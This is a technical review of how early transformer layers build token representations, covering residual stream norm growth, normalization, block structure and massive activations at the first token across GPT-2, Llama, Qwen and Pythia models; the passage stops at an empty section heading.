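# How early transformer layers build token representations: evidence from vector norms and activation patching

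## From a token to a vector: the parts of the model that matter here

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The network represents each piece of the input as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of processing steps called blocks. The starting vectors come from a lookup table and contain no information about the surrounding text. After one or two blocks, they are usually much larger in magnitude and point in a different direction. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute, want to know what those first blocks have added.

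The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right and generate it one piece at a time. Researchers usually study GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, because it is small and public. It is also less dated than its age suggests. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka compares it with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 and notes how similar their structures still are.

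### From text to a row of numbers

Before the network starts, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary. *Tokenization*, a Calvin University course exercise, runs the phrase "I visited Muskegon" through the tokenizer of a small version of GPT-2 and gets five tokens: "I", "visited", "Mus", "ke" and "gon". The tokenizer keeps the common words whole but splits Muskegon, the name of a city in Michigan, into three tokens. Each token has an id, which is its place in the vocabulary of 50,257 entries. The ids here are 314, 8672, 2629, 365 and 14520.

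The id selects a row in the embedding table, and that row is the token embedding. GPT-2's table has 50,257 rows (*Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, 2025). The number of columns equals the model's width, which in Pythia, a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI built for studies of this kind, ranges from 512 in the smallest model to 5,120 in the largest. Training fixed the numbers in each row, so the model only looks them up at run time, and row 14520 is the same whatever comes before "gon".

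A model also needs information about the order of its tokens. GPT-2 provides this by adding a second vector for each position in the text, so the starting state at position i is emb(xᵢ) + pos(i), in the notation of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Most later models instead use rotary position embeddings, which leave the starting vector unchanged. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that they rotate pairs of numbers inside the attention calculation by an angle that depends on position. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) describes one such model, which rotates only the first quarter of the dimensions. This difference affects measurements of "the embedding" because the first vector in a rotary model is only the token's row in the embedding table, while in GPT-2 it is already the sum of the token and position vectors.

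### What happens inside a block

The five vectors now enter layer 0, the first block. It has two parts, or sublayers: attention, then an MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) breaks the work of one head into three steps. The head first multiplies the vector at every position by a learned matrix to get a value vector. It then takes a weighted average of the value vectors for each destination position. Finally, it multiplies that average by a second learned matrix and adds the result to the destination's vector. The head computes the weights by comparing a query vector from the destination with a key vector from each candidate source. A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so a head at "I", the first token, can use only "I". A head at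 "gon" might take most of its average from "Mus" and so bring over some information about how the name began.

The MLP multiplies a vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. The middle stage typically has four times as many numbers as the input vector. The same MLP runs separately at each of the five positions.

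Attention is therefore the only way information moves between positions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also treats this division of labour as basic to the block. If the vector at "gon" contains any information about "Mus", an attention head put it there. Activation patching experiments, which copy the vector at a single position from one run of the model into another, rely heavily on this fact.

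Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the whole block in a form that comes down to two lines, where h is the vector at each position on entry:

h′ = h + Attn(Norm(h))

h_next = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

Norm( ) stands for a normalization step that comes up shortly. The plus signs deserve attention first. Neither sublayer replaces the vector. Each computes something from a normalized copy and adds it to the original. Write h₀ for the starting vector, a₀ and m₀ for what the attention and MLP of layer 0 add, a₁ and m₁ for the additions of layer 1, and substitute:

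h₁ = h₀ + a₀ + m₀

h₂ = h₀ + a₀ + m₀ + a₁ + m₁

After L blocks the vector is h₀ plus 2L additions. Elhage and colleagues gave this running sum its current name, the residual stream, and introduced the terms "reads from" for a sublayer taking the stream as input and "writes to" for adding its output to the stream. The embedding is the first term in the sum, and a later sublayer can cancel it only by adding its negative.

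The sum is exact, but each term after the first depends on the earlier ones. The layer 0 MLP computes m₀ from h₀ + a₀, and layer 1 computes a₁ from the sum so far, so a change to the embedding alters every later term. An embedding can therefore have a large effect on the output even when its own term in the final sum is tiny.

Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no blocks, so that only the first term remains. It passes the token's embedding straight to the unembedding, the model's last matrix, which turns a vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Such a model can predict the next token only from the current one, so at best it learns which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". For "I visited Muskegon" it would predict whatever most often follows "gon". Full-sized models keep this direct path, but they need the blocks to use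 any context.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) still writes the standard transformer as this sum, but some of the newest models are exceptions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes widening the residual stream into several parallel streams with learned mixing between them. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not apply directly to models with several.

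### Length, direction and the normalization step

Two measurements of vectors recur in the evidence. The norm of a vector is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their norms. It depends only on the vectors' directions and ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite).

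A two-dimensional example shows how a layer's output can change the stream's direction. Let the embedding be e = (3, 4), with norm 5, and suppose that layer 0 writes w = (12, −9), with norm 15. Their dot product is 36 − 36 = 0, so they are perpendicular. Adding them gives a stream of (15, −5), with norm about 15.8. Its cosine similarity is 0.95 with w and 0.32 with e. The sum still contains all of the embedding, but it points in nearly the same direction as w.

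Csordás and colleagues use the cosine between a sublayer's output and the residual stream it is added to as a rough gauge of what the sublayer is doing. A value near zero means the sublayer is writing something new, a positive value means it is strengthening what is already there, and a negative value means it is erasing some of it. They note that if a sublayer erases one thing while writing another, the cosine will show only the erasure.

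Length would be a simple guide to importance if sublayers took the stream as it is. They do not. Each one works from a copy that has gone through normalization, in most recent models a version called RMSNorm. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, define it as follows. Compute the root mean square of the n entries,

RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n),

divide every entry by it, and multiply each by a learned gain. The older LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the mean of the entries first and is otherwise much the same. Since RMS(x) is just the norm divided by √n, multiplying x by a positive number c multiplies RMS(x) by c as well, and the two cancel:

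Norm(cx) = Norm(x).

With gains of 1, normalization turns both (3, 4) and (30, 40) into (0.85, 1.13), so a sublayer receives the same input in either case. Likewise, doubling every vector in the residual stream would not change the next sublayer's input. For extremely short vectors this is only approximate, because implementations add a very small constant under the square root to avoid division by zero.

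RMSNorm does preserve the relative sizes of the terms in the sum, because it divides them all by the same number. In the example, it turns (15, −5) into (1.34, −0.45), of which the embedding contributes (0.27, 0.36). If layer 0 had written nothing, the embedding would have become (0.85, 1.13), about three times larger. If w were ten times longer, the embedding's contribution would be only about a thirtieth of (0.85, 1.13). A long write therefore shrinks the normalized contribution of everything already in the stream, even though it leaves the earlier vectors themselves unchanged.

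Later sublayers can still read the token embedding when other terms in the sum are larger. A sublayer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, which can pick out particular directions. A matrix that picked out only the direction of (3, 4) would recover the embedding's share of the sum without interference from w, because w is perpendicular to that direction. A space of thousands of dimensions has plenty of room for this, and Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings in large models mostly occupy a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. Norms therefore show which terms dominate the stream, but not which ones later sublayers use.

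Because of the normalization, each sublayer gets an input of standard size, so before training its output has about the same expected norm at every depth. These outputs accumulate in the stream, so Csordás and colleagues expect the stream to lengthen with depth and later blocks to have less effect on its direction. Whether this happens in trained models has to be measured.

### Blocks in sequence and blocks in parallel

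The two-line equations describe a sequential block: the MLP starts from h′, after attention has written. GPT-2 and Llama work this way. Some models run both sublayers from the same input instead:

h_next = h + Attn(Norm(h)) + MLP(Norm(h))

Developers use parallel blocks for speed, and *CodeFuse-13B* (2023) reports a throughput gain of about 15%. Common advice was to avoid them in models below 6 billion parameters, but Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) used them at every size in *Pythia* and found that their models performed about as well as sequential models of the same size.

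In Pythia, the layer 0 MLP takes only h₀ as input, and because Pythia uses rotary positions, h₀ is just the token's row in the embedding table. The MLP's output m₀ is therefore a fixed vector for each token, so one could compute it once for the entire vocabulary and store the results as a second lookup table. Adding a token's m₀ to its embedding gives its effective embedding, which is the representation layer 0 computes from that token alone. In GPT-2, the MLP takes h₀ + a₀, so m₀ is not necessarily fixed for each token. a₀ may already contain information from earlier tokens, though how much it contains in practice has to be measured.

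Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, call the first layer an extension of the embedding and describe it as a function of the current token only. Strictly, that is true of the MLP in a parallel block but not of the whole block, because the attention heads in all of these models can draw on earlier positions. One question for the evidence is whether the description is nearly true of sequential models as well. In GPT-2, which is sequential, an MLP could combine the "gon" of "Muskegon" with "Mus" and "ke" as early as layer 0. In Pythia, which is parallel, the first MLP with access to all three fragments is in layer 1.

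### Which layer is the first?

Papers differ in how they number layers. Csordás and colleagues count blocks from zero. Meng and colleagues assign 0 to the embedding, so their layer 1 is the first block. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in a widely used primer on transformer interpretability, also count from 1. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) places the start of word assembly in "Layer 1", which could mean the first block or the second. In the rest of this report, layer 0 is the first block and layer 1 is the second.

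Many researchers collect the residual stream with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which returns a list of states. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the list contains the output of the embedding stage, followed by one entry per layer. Counting from 0, entry 1 is the output of layer 0, so a plot that uses entry numbers as layer numbers is off by one. In some models, the last entry has also gone through an extra normalization, which can make the length of the residual stream vectors seem to change abruptly at the end.

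### What the first blocks add, and how one would know

In the Calvin exercise, the small GPT-2 continued the phrase with "and I was surprised to find that the city". Row 14520 of the table, which represents "gon" in any word, is unlikely to have supplied "city". The model may have combined the three fragments into a place name, or the word "visited" may have been enough. The output doesn't show which explanation is correct, or which block was responsible.

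The first blocks might only translate each embedding into a form that later blocks can use, might already join neighbouring tokens into words, or might do some of both. To find out which, researchers have compared the lengths of vectors before and after each block (the easiest thing to measure), multiplied out the weights without running the model, deleted layer 0 to see what fails, copied activations between runs, and trained models with altered designs. Each method has limitations. For example, later sublayers may not use a long vector, and a model with a missing part can fail for reasons that have little to do with the part's normal job.

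## How long the vectors are before and after the first blocks

### The starting length

Token embeddings are short compared with almost everything the blocks add to them. In *The Unseen Bias*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) found average text embedding norms of 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.38 for Qwen3-8B and 1.09 for Llama 3.2 3B. Each vector has thousands of entries, so the individual entries are tiny. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the width is 3,584, a norm of 0.80 corresponds to a root mean square of only 0.013.

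Normalization scales the embedding up to a root mean square of 1 before the first sublayer. Ignoring the learned gains, the attention heads in layer 0 of Qwen2.5-7B therefore receive a copy about 75 times longer than the embedding. The model then adds their output to the original embedding. Unless the weights shrink the vector by a similar factor, that output will be much longer than the embedding.

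*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the length of an embedding with that of the first MLP's output at the very start of training. If every weight in the embedding table and the MLP starts as a random number of typical size 1/d^γ, where d is the width and the developer chooses γ, an embedding has a norm of about s = √d/d^γ. The MLP's input has entries of about 1. The MLP multiplies it by two random matrices, each of which scales the entries by about s, so the output has entries of about s² and a norm of about √d · s². That is √d · s times the norm of the embedding. This factor is 1 when γ = 1, so the two vectors are about equally long. With the conventional setting γ = 1/2, it is √d, or 64 in a model of width 4,096. This estimate ignores constant factors, such as the effect of the nonlinear function, but it means that a long output from the first MLP is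 not necessarily something the model learned.

*Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), a study of the Pythia models by the AI safety company Conjecture, reports that the normalization gains in layer 0 typically fell during training while those in later layers rose. Smaller gains in layer 0 would offset part of the stretching.

Some models, such as Google's Gemma, lengthen the vectors before layer 0 by multiplying each embedding by the square root of the model's width, as the original 2017 transformer did. Gemma-2-2B has a width of 2,304, so the factor is 48. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) found that norms in this model grew only 1.5-fold over the layers they analysed, compared with 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small and 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B-Base. The longer starting vectors are probably part of the reason, but Gemma 2 also normalizes each sublayer's output before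 adding it to the residual stream, which limits the size of what each sublayer adds.

*SiameseNorm* (2026) describes a test in which a normalization step right after the embedding table raised the starting norm from about 2 to about 45. The norms in the early layers became much more even, but perplexity, a measure of prediction error, got worse by 0.4. So at least in that model, the low starting norm did no harm and may have been useful.

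Absolute lengths are hard to compare between models. Normalization cancels any overall scale, so a model with every embedding and every write twice as long would make the same predictions. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) describes models drifting in this way late in training, as the outputs of attention and the MLP keep getting longer and the embeddings grow to match. The final states in *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) have a root mean square of 22.0 in GPT-2, 8.9 in Qwen2.5 and 0.70 in Llama 3.2. Ratios of lengths within one model are more informative than the thirtyfold gap between GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, which is little help in understanding how their computations differ.

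### Growth with depth

Shin (2026), in *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models*, ran 36 short prompts through three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the norm of the residual stream at five depths. One of the three, EXAONE, comes from the South Korean company LG. These are the medians over all token positions:

| Model | Embedding | After a quarter of the blocks | After half | After three quarters | At the end |
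|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 blocks) | 0.95 | 45.0 | 72.9 | 134 | 564 |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B (32 blocks) | 0.52 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 19.1 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 blocks) | 0.57 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 27.1 | 71.6 |

(The embedding figure for Qwen2.5-7B is higher than the 0.80 from Li and colleagues. They probably counted each entry in the table once, whereas common tokens recur in Shin's prompts.)

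In all three models, the vectors grow fastest in the first quarter of the blocks, where their norm increases 47-fold in Qwen, 6-fold in EXAONE and 11-fold in Llama. The middle half has twice as many blocks, but the norm increases only 3- to 6-fold there. Average growth per block is 74% in Qwen, 26% in EXAONE and 35% in Llama in the first quarter, compared with 8% to 12% in the middle half.

The last column needs caution because common software returns the final state after an extra normalization. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) reports norms from before that step for LLaMA-Omni, a speech model built on Llama 3.1 8B. They rise from about 5 at block 8 to between 40 and 45 at the last block, well short of Shin's 71.6. *Fill the GAP* (2026) reports that, after normalization, the final state in a model derived from Qwen2.5-VL-7B is about 290 times longer than a text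 embedding. But the normalization's gains have a norm of 240.7, so the ratio depends much more on them than on what the blocks wrote. *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?* (2026) puts the embeddings of Qwen3-1.7B at about 3 and its last-layer states at about 45, but those states may also have been measured after normalization.

Shin's first measurement after the embedding comes seven or eight blocks in, so it does not isolate the contribution of layer 0. For recent models, there seem to be no published figures for the vector lengths of ordinary tokens immediately after layer 0. Csordás, Manning and Potts plotted norms layer by layer but did not tabulate them. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) gives the closest numbers, but they are for the start token, a marker that software places before the text. Layer 0 lengthens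 its vector from 1.13 to 19.92 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.14 to 6.02 in Mistral 7B, factors of about 18 and 43. The start token is a poor guide to ordinary tokens because nothing comes before it and its vector later becomes exceptionally long.

In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the residual stream's entries on ordinary text is about 2 after layer 0 and nearly 16 after layer 11, the last layer. Because the stream has 768 entries per token, these values correspond to norms of roughly 55 and 440.

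Within a single layer, the vectors of ordinary tokens have similar lengths. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports little variation in length at each layer in seven models from four families, and less in wider models. Shin's measurements at the last token of each prompt are consistent with this. After eight blocks of Llama-3.1-8B, the median length was 6.17 and the longest of the 36 vectors was 7.43. The median therefore describes the length of an ordinary token's vector at a given depth fairly well.

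### What a long write does to a short embedding

If an embedding has norm 1 and layer 0 adds a perpendicular vector of norm 20, the sum has norm √(1² + 20²) ≈ 20.02. The norms of 1 and 20 are close to those for the start token in Llama 3.2 3B. The sum's cosine similarity is 1/20.02 ≈ 0.05 with the embedding and 0.999 with the added vector, so layer 0 has turned the residual stream by about 87 degrees.

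Assuming a right angle is realistic. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found a cosine near zero between the first layer's output and the residual stream it is added to. They take this as a sign that the layer mainly gathers context from neighbouring tokens. The cosine alone can't establish that, because a vector computed from only the current token could be just as perpendicular to the embedding.

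A later matrix can still detect the token's embedding in the sum, even though the write is about 20 times as long. Suppose the width is 4,096 and the write points in a random direction. Its component along any direction chosen in advance is then typically about 20/√4,096 = 0.31. A matrix that picks out the embedding's direction would get a signal of 1 from the embedding and noise of about 0.31 from the write. This is enough to check for one particular token, but not to pick the right token out of GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, since around 35 wrong ones would score above 1 by chance (assuming that their embeddings also have norm 1 and point in unrelated directions).

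The vector that layer 0 adds to the stream can also identify the token. If layer 0 rotated a copy of each embedding by 90 degrees, made it twenty times longer and added it to the original, it would produce exactly the numbers in the example, and each embedding could still be recovered from its sum. Similarly, the effective embeddings of two tokens in Pythia can be told apart by their largest component, as long as the first MLP writes different vectors for the two tokens. A cosine of 0.05 means that the token's representation has changed almost completely, but the token's identity can still be fully preserved.

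### Why the stream keeps growing

In early work from 2023, researchers looked closely at growth after the first few blocks of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. They measured norms over dozens of prompts, excluding the first position. The residual stream's norm grows fastest at the beginning, then by about 4.5% per block from layer 5 to layer 41, which compounds to a factor of about 4.9 over those 36 blocks. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the growth rate rises with depth, and in some of EleutherAI's models the norm falls in the last two layers.

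This steady growth is odd because every sublayer receives an input of standard size. Later outputs can be longer only if the later weights are larger, or if some property of the input that survives normalization produces a stronger response. There is good evidence for larger weights in GPT-2 XL. The combined value and output matrices of its attention heads grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When researchers fed its MLPs random vectors of a fixed size, the outputs grew at the same rate as the real ones between layers 30 and 43. The match is incomplete, because the random vectors activated about four times as many of the MLP's hidden units as real text does, and the outputs were much longer than the real ones.

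To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, a vector perpendicular to it has to be √(1.045² − 1) = 0.30 times as long as the stream. The sublayer outputs in GPT-2 XL are shorter than that, so they must point partly along the existing stream.

The researchers favored the explanation that a model can overshadow old information more easily than it can cancel it. To cancel a vector v, a block has to write −v at the right length. But the block receives only a normalized copy of the stream, in which v has been divided by a number that varies from token to token, so it would have to predict that number. Writing each new vector slightly longer than the last avoids the need for this prediction, because older vectors then shrink as a share of the stream. With growth of 4.5% per block, a vector written at layer 5 has about a fifth of its original share by layer 41.

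In GPT-2 XL, the vector at the first position gets shorter towards the end of the network, which fits this explanation well. That vector depends only on the first token, so the required length is easy to predict when every text opens with the same marker. But in EleutherAI's models the late shortening also affects ordinary tokens, so those models can apparently cancel some of what is in the stream. Alternatively, the last two layers may be doing something specific to these models' output vocabulary. Weight decay is a further difficulty for the explanation, because it penalizes large weights during training and so discourages weights from growing. However, developers often exempt the normalization gains from this penalty, and the gains could provide the amplification.

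Other readers of the 2023 results doubted that the growth has to serve a purpose. Many systems that repeatedly apply a similar step grow or shrink exponentially, and a stack of transformer blocks might be one of them. The researchers said they had some evidence for how the growth happens but only a guess about why.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) instead proposes that the growth encodes depth, and that the network learns to express this code through its normalization gains. Many others see the growth as a defect, and some damp it with methods such as LayerNorm scaling. Normalization removes the stream's length before each sublayer, so any depth code has to work through the gains or through changes in the stream's direction.

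### How much each layer changes the stream

Whatever its cause, growth makes later writes less effective at turning the stream. Li and colleagues give a formula for this. If a write of norm C meets a stream of norm ‖h‖ at an angle φ, it turns the stream through an angle θ, where

tan θ = C sin φ / (‖h‖ + C cos φ).

When a layer adds a perpendicular vector of norm 20 to the residual stream, the stream's direction turns by 87 degrees if its norm was 1, by 45 degrees if it was 20, and by less than 6 degrees if it was 200. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes how a layer can produce an update that is "nonzero" and yet "functionally weak".

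Models that accept images give a natural test of the formula, because they feed image vectors and text embeddings into the same blocks. In the four models that Li and colleagues examined, image vectors entered with average norms between about 4.6 and 57, and text embeddings with norms of about 1. (*LatentLens* (2026) also found that image vectors were longer, often by a factor of ten to a hundred.) As the formula predicts, the image vectors changed direction more slowly from layer to layer than the text embeddings did, and the difference was smaller in models where the two kinds of vector had more similar starting lengths.

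Csordás and colleagues measured the effect of growth in text models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B, on ten school math problems from GSM8K. For each layer, they divided the norm of the layer's output by the norm of the stream on entry. The stream grows rapidly, and the sublayer outputs grow more slowly. The ratio stays fairly steady through the first half of the network, drops sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and recovers only in the last few layers. In principle, training could have kept the ratio steady by enlarging the later weights, but weight decay works against that.

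The cosines change at the same depth, so two different measurements suggest that what the layers do changes halfway through. The cosine is near zero at the first layer, then mostly positive for a stretch of layers, which strengthen what is already in the stream. For the rest of the first half, the values are mostly negative, so these layers erase more than they reinforce. The values become positive again around the middle.

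To see whether later layers depend on these writes, the researchers recorded every layer's output on a prompt, then reran the prompt, skipping one layer at a time, and compared the results. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed what later layers wrote. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, but it changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping an early layer did.

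A second version of the experiment skipped the layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the effect only at the positions after it. In this version, skipping layers in the second half of the network had little effect on those later positions, apart from a few layers at the very top. The late layers must have been working on the prediction at the current position and producing little that later positions use. Converting the intermediate states directly into predictions supports this, because those predictions move quickly towards the final ones from about the middle of the network onwards.

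In Llama 3.1 70B, it is the early layers that prepare material for other layers and other positions, so the effects of the first blocks should be spread widely through the rest of the computation. Csordás and colleagues found much the same pattern in the 8B and 405B versions, and a weaker form of it in two smaller Qwen 3 models. Qwen 3 32B, however, uses all its layers, its early layers matter less than its late ones, and it seems to combine information from different positions only from around layer 40. The evidence comes mostly from a few mathematics problems, and the skipping experiments measure the largest change at any position, which a single unusual token could determine.

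### Long vectors and important ones

A vector's length doesn't always show how much it matters to the prediction. The late layers of Llama 3.1 70B write vectors that are short relative to the stream, yet removing one makes the prediction worse. Large values can also have little effect. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that, because of normalization, a single entry of the stream can become very large without much changing what the next block computes. The long vector that layer 0 writes could in principle have little effect too, and testing this requires changing or removing it.

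Differences in length between tokens at the same layer may still carry a signal, even when the overall scale is arbitrary. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) marks the tokens with unusually long final-layer vectors while Qwen3-8B reasons through five sample problems. They tend to be words that are key to the reasoning, such as "if", "therefore" and "check". However, five samples chosen for illustration do not establish a rule, and they concern only the last layer, where the model is about to turn each vector into a prediction.

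Mean norms can also be misleading. After eight blocks of Llama-3.1-8B, the median norm in Shin's data is 6.4, but the largest is 531. The extreme values belong to the special token at the start of each of the 36 prompts, which together contain 474 vectors. If all 36 of these tokens have norms of about 531, the mean is about 46, seven times the median and far from the norm of any actual token. A plot of mean norms could therefore show a large jump at a layer where the norms of ordinary tokens hardly changed.

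Measurements taken right after layer 0 are less affected by this. In the Pythia models that Conjecture studied, the first two blocks showed no extreme values at any point in training, and the outliers did not fully form until block 2 or 3. Ruscio and colleagues found a similar pattern for the start token in Llama 3.2 3B, whose norm was 19.92 after layer 0 and 594 after layer 5.

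## Why the first token's vector grows far larger than the rest

The start token's vector in Llama 3.2 3B grows about 30-fold between layer 0 and layer 5, then stops growing. Ruscio and colleagues found that its norm is almost the same after layer 20 as after layer 5, about 14 times that of a typical token at the same depth. In Mistral 7B, the norm is 265.00 after layer 5 and 268.78 after layer 20, again about 14 times that of a typical token.

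A handful of entries, which researchers call massive activations, account for most of the length of the first token's vector. The usual definition, quoted in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, requires an entry to be above 100 in absolute value and at least 1,000 times the median for its layer. Small models show the same pattern at lower values, so these thresholds don't apply to them.

### A path that depends on one token

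At the first position, which has no earlier ones to draw on, every head gives the position itself a weight of exactly 1. The comparison of queries and keys then has no effect, and attention reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix M, which is the product of each head's value and output matrices, summed over the heads. For the first position, a sequential block becomes:

x′ = x + M · Norm(x)

x_next = x′ + MLP(Norm(x′))

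These equations include nothing from the rest of the text. Ruscio and colleagues call the first position a closed dynamical system because its embedding alone determines its vector at every later layer. They ran eight prompts that shared a start token and differed afterwards. In both models, the norm at the first position had a standard deviation of exactly zero across these prompts at every layer they measured.

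When a model's software always adds the same start token, the first vector at each layer is the same in every run, so copying it from one run into another changes nothing. The Qwen models have no such token, so their first vector depends on the first word of the text.

This explains why the vector is constant but not why it is long, since a fixed function could also produce a short one.

### An early MLP writes the large values

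In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tracked the three largest entries of the residual stream through several Llama and Qwen models. Initially, the entries at the first position are about as large as those elsewhere. Then one or two early sublayers, which they call step-up blocks, add extreme values to a few entries. These values persist because later sublayers add values two to three orders of magnitude smaller to the same entries. Near the end of the model, one or more step-down blocks add values of about the same size and opposite sign, which returns the entries to the normal range.

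(Their "blocks" are sublayers counted from 1. Block 4 of LLaMA-2-7B is the MLP of layer 1, and block 62 is the MLP of layer 30.)

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, found the same two layers in LLaMA-2-7B. They measured the average norm of the first token's vector as 3.49 just before the MLP of layer 1 and 932.25 just after it.

The cancellation is less clear in the measurements by Ruscio and colleagues. After the last layer, the start token's norm falls to 248 in Llama 3.2 3B but rises to 326 in Mistral 7B. If their software returned the last state after the final normalization, as common software does, neither number is much evidence for or against cancellation.

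An MLP can lengthen a vector 267-fold in one step because of its design. Most recent models use a gated MLP, which multiplies its input h by two matrices instead of one and then multiplies the two results together, entry by entry:

MLP(h) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate · h) × (W_up · h))

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to roughly zero. If h has a component of size c along a direction that affects the outputs of both matrices, c appears in both factors, and their product grows with c². Sun and colleagues approximate the k-th entry of the output as λ_k(s · h)², where s is a unit vector called the trigger direction. The weights make λ_k very large for a few entries, and these entries share nearly the same s, so they become large together and in almost fixed proportions.

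The first token's vector lines up with s because it has passed through M, which is the same for every first token. Sun and colleagues tried each vocabulary item in the first position and found that between 98.4% and 99.9% produced massive activations, depending on the model. Most of the items that didn't were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. Later in a text, the same vocabulary items rarely produced massive activations.

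Wang and colleagues report a similar contrast in LLaMA-2-7B, where a token in the first position has a component of around 1.5 along the trigger direction and the same token in the second position has a much smaller one. Even random vectors became longer than the vectors of ordinary tokens when they replaced the first embedding, so the token itself evidently matters very little.

Most of the evidence favours position as the cause. Ruscio and colleagues studied a different measurement from vector length, the heavy attention that later tokens give the first one, and attributed it to the start token rather than its position. When they replaced the start token of Llama 3.2 1B with a random uncommon token, the first token's average attention weight fell below 0.05 even in the strongest head. But when they moved the start token to position 8, the ordinary token now in first place still received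 0.59. Other researchers have found massive activations in the same model on random tokens with no start token.

### One layer, one direction, one entry

Wang and colleagues predict the direction of the long vectors from the weights alone. They approximate each layer by a single matrix and compute its leading singular vector, which is the direction of the longest output the matrix can produce from an input of length 1. For layer 1 of LLaMA-2-7B, this prediction is within 6.05 degrees of the actual direction. The long vectors also point in nearly the same direction regardless of text, position or layer, with an average angle of 3.1 degrees between pairs.

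The same approach explains the cancellation. If a layer adds Rx to a long vector x and the result is short, Rx must be close to −x. This means x must be close to an eigenvector of R with a negative eigenvalue, and layer 30 has such an eigenvector.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also traces the outliers to one layer but attributes them partly to the normalization step before that layer's MLP. This step, RMSNorm, would make all vectors equally long if it had no learned gains. In the critical layer of Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector is concentrated in entries with large gains, so it is longer than the others when it reaches the MLP. When the researchers removed this normalization step, the massive activations were much smaller but still present. When they removed the MLP instead, massive activations still appeared in the intermediate layers and then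 faded. This fits poorly with the paper's title, because some other part of the model must have produced those activations.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the narrowest account in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They examined the input to the layer 1 MLP in Llama 3.2 1B, using random tokens without a start token. At the first position, entry 894 was 8.81, and no other entry exceeded 2 in absolute value. At the other four positions, entry 894 was between −0.76 and 1.03.

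They then fed the MLP random vectors. The MLP produced massive activations when the largest value was at entry 894, but not when it was at entry 0 or 1742. This is because a large value at entry 894 acts almost entirely through one column of the MLP's output weight matrix, and that column is close to zero except in a few places. The other five models they examined also have an entry that triggers massive activations, although its position differs and in some of them the trigger is a large negative value.

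This is a more specific version of what Sun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues describe, since a single entry is also a direction. The accounts differ in their mathematics. Sun and colleagues assume that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged for these tokens, but Mao and colleagues found this roughly true only in LLaMA-2-7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output was 0.23. Mao and colleagues still derive growth with c², assuming only that the trigger entry is very large.

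It is less certain whether the entry is necessary. Mao and colleagues overwrote it at the first position and measured the share of attention the first token received in the next layer. The share fell from 0.89 to about 0.46 when they set the entry to −7.5 or lower, but stayed near 0.89 for every value down to −2.5. That range includes zero, where the entry contributes nothing, so the rest of the vector must have been enough to keep attention on the first token.

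The studies mostly agree on which layer makes the first token's vector jump in size, once their layer numbers are converted to the same scheme. Three of them place the jump in layer 1 of LLaMA-2-7B. Shi and colleagues list layer 7 for Qwen3-8B and layer 4 for Qwen2.5-7B. If they count from 1, these layers match the step-up blocks that Sun and colleagues report, though Sun and colleagues find a second step-up block in Qwen2.5-7B. The clearest conflict is over Llama 3.1 8B. Shi and colleagues put the jump at their layer 6, or 7 in the chat version, while Mao and colleagues put it in layer 1 of a DeepSeek model built on Llama 8B. The two groups define a jump differently, which may partly explain the conflict.

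Wang and colleagues saw no long vectors among the initial tokens in Mistral 7B, which also conflicts with what Ruscio and colleagues found. Both observations could be correct, because Wang and colleagues define the initial token as the first token of the user's own text, whereas Ruscio and colleagues measured the start token that software adds.

### Full stops and line breaks

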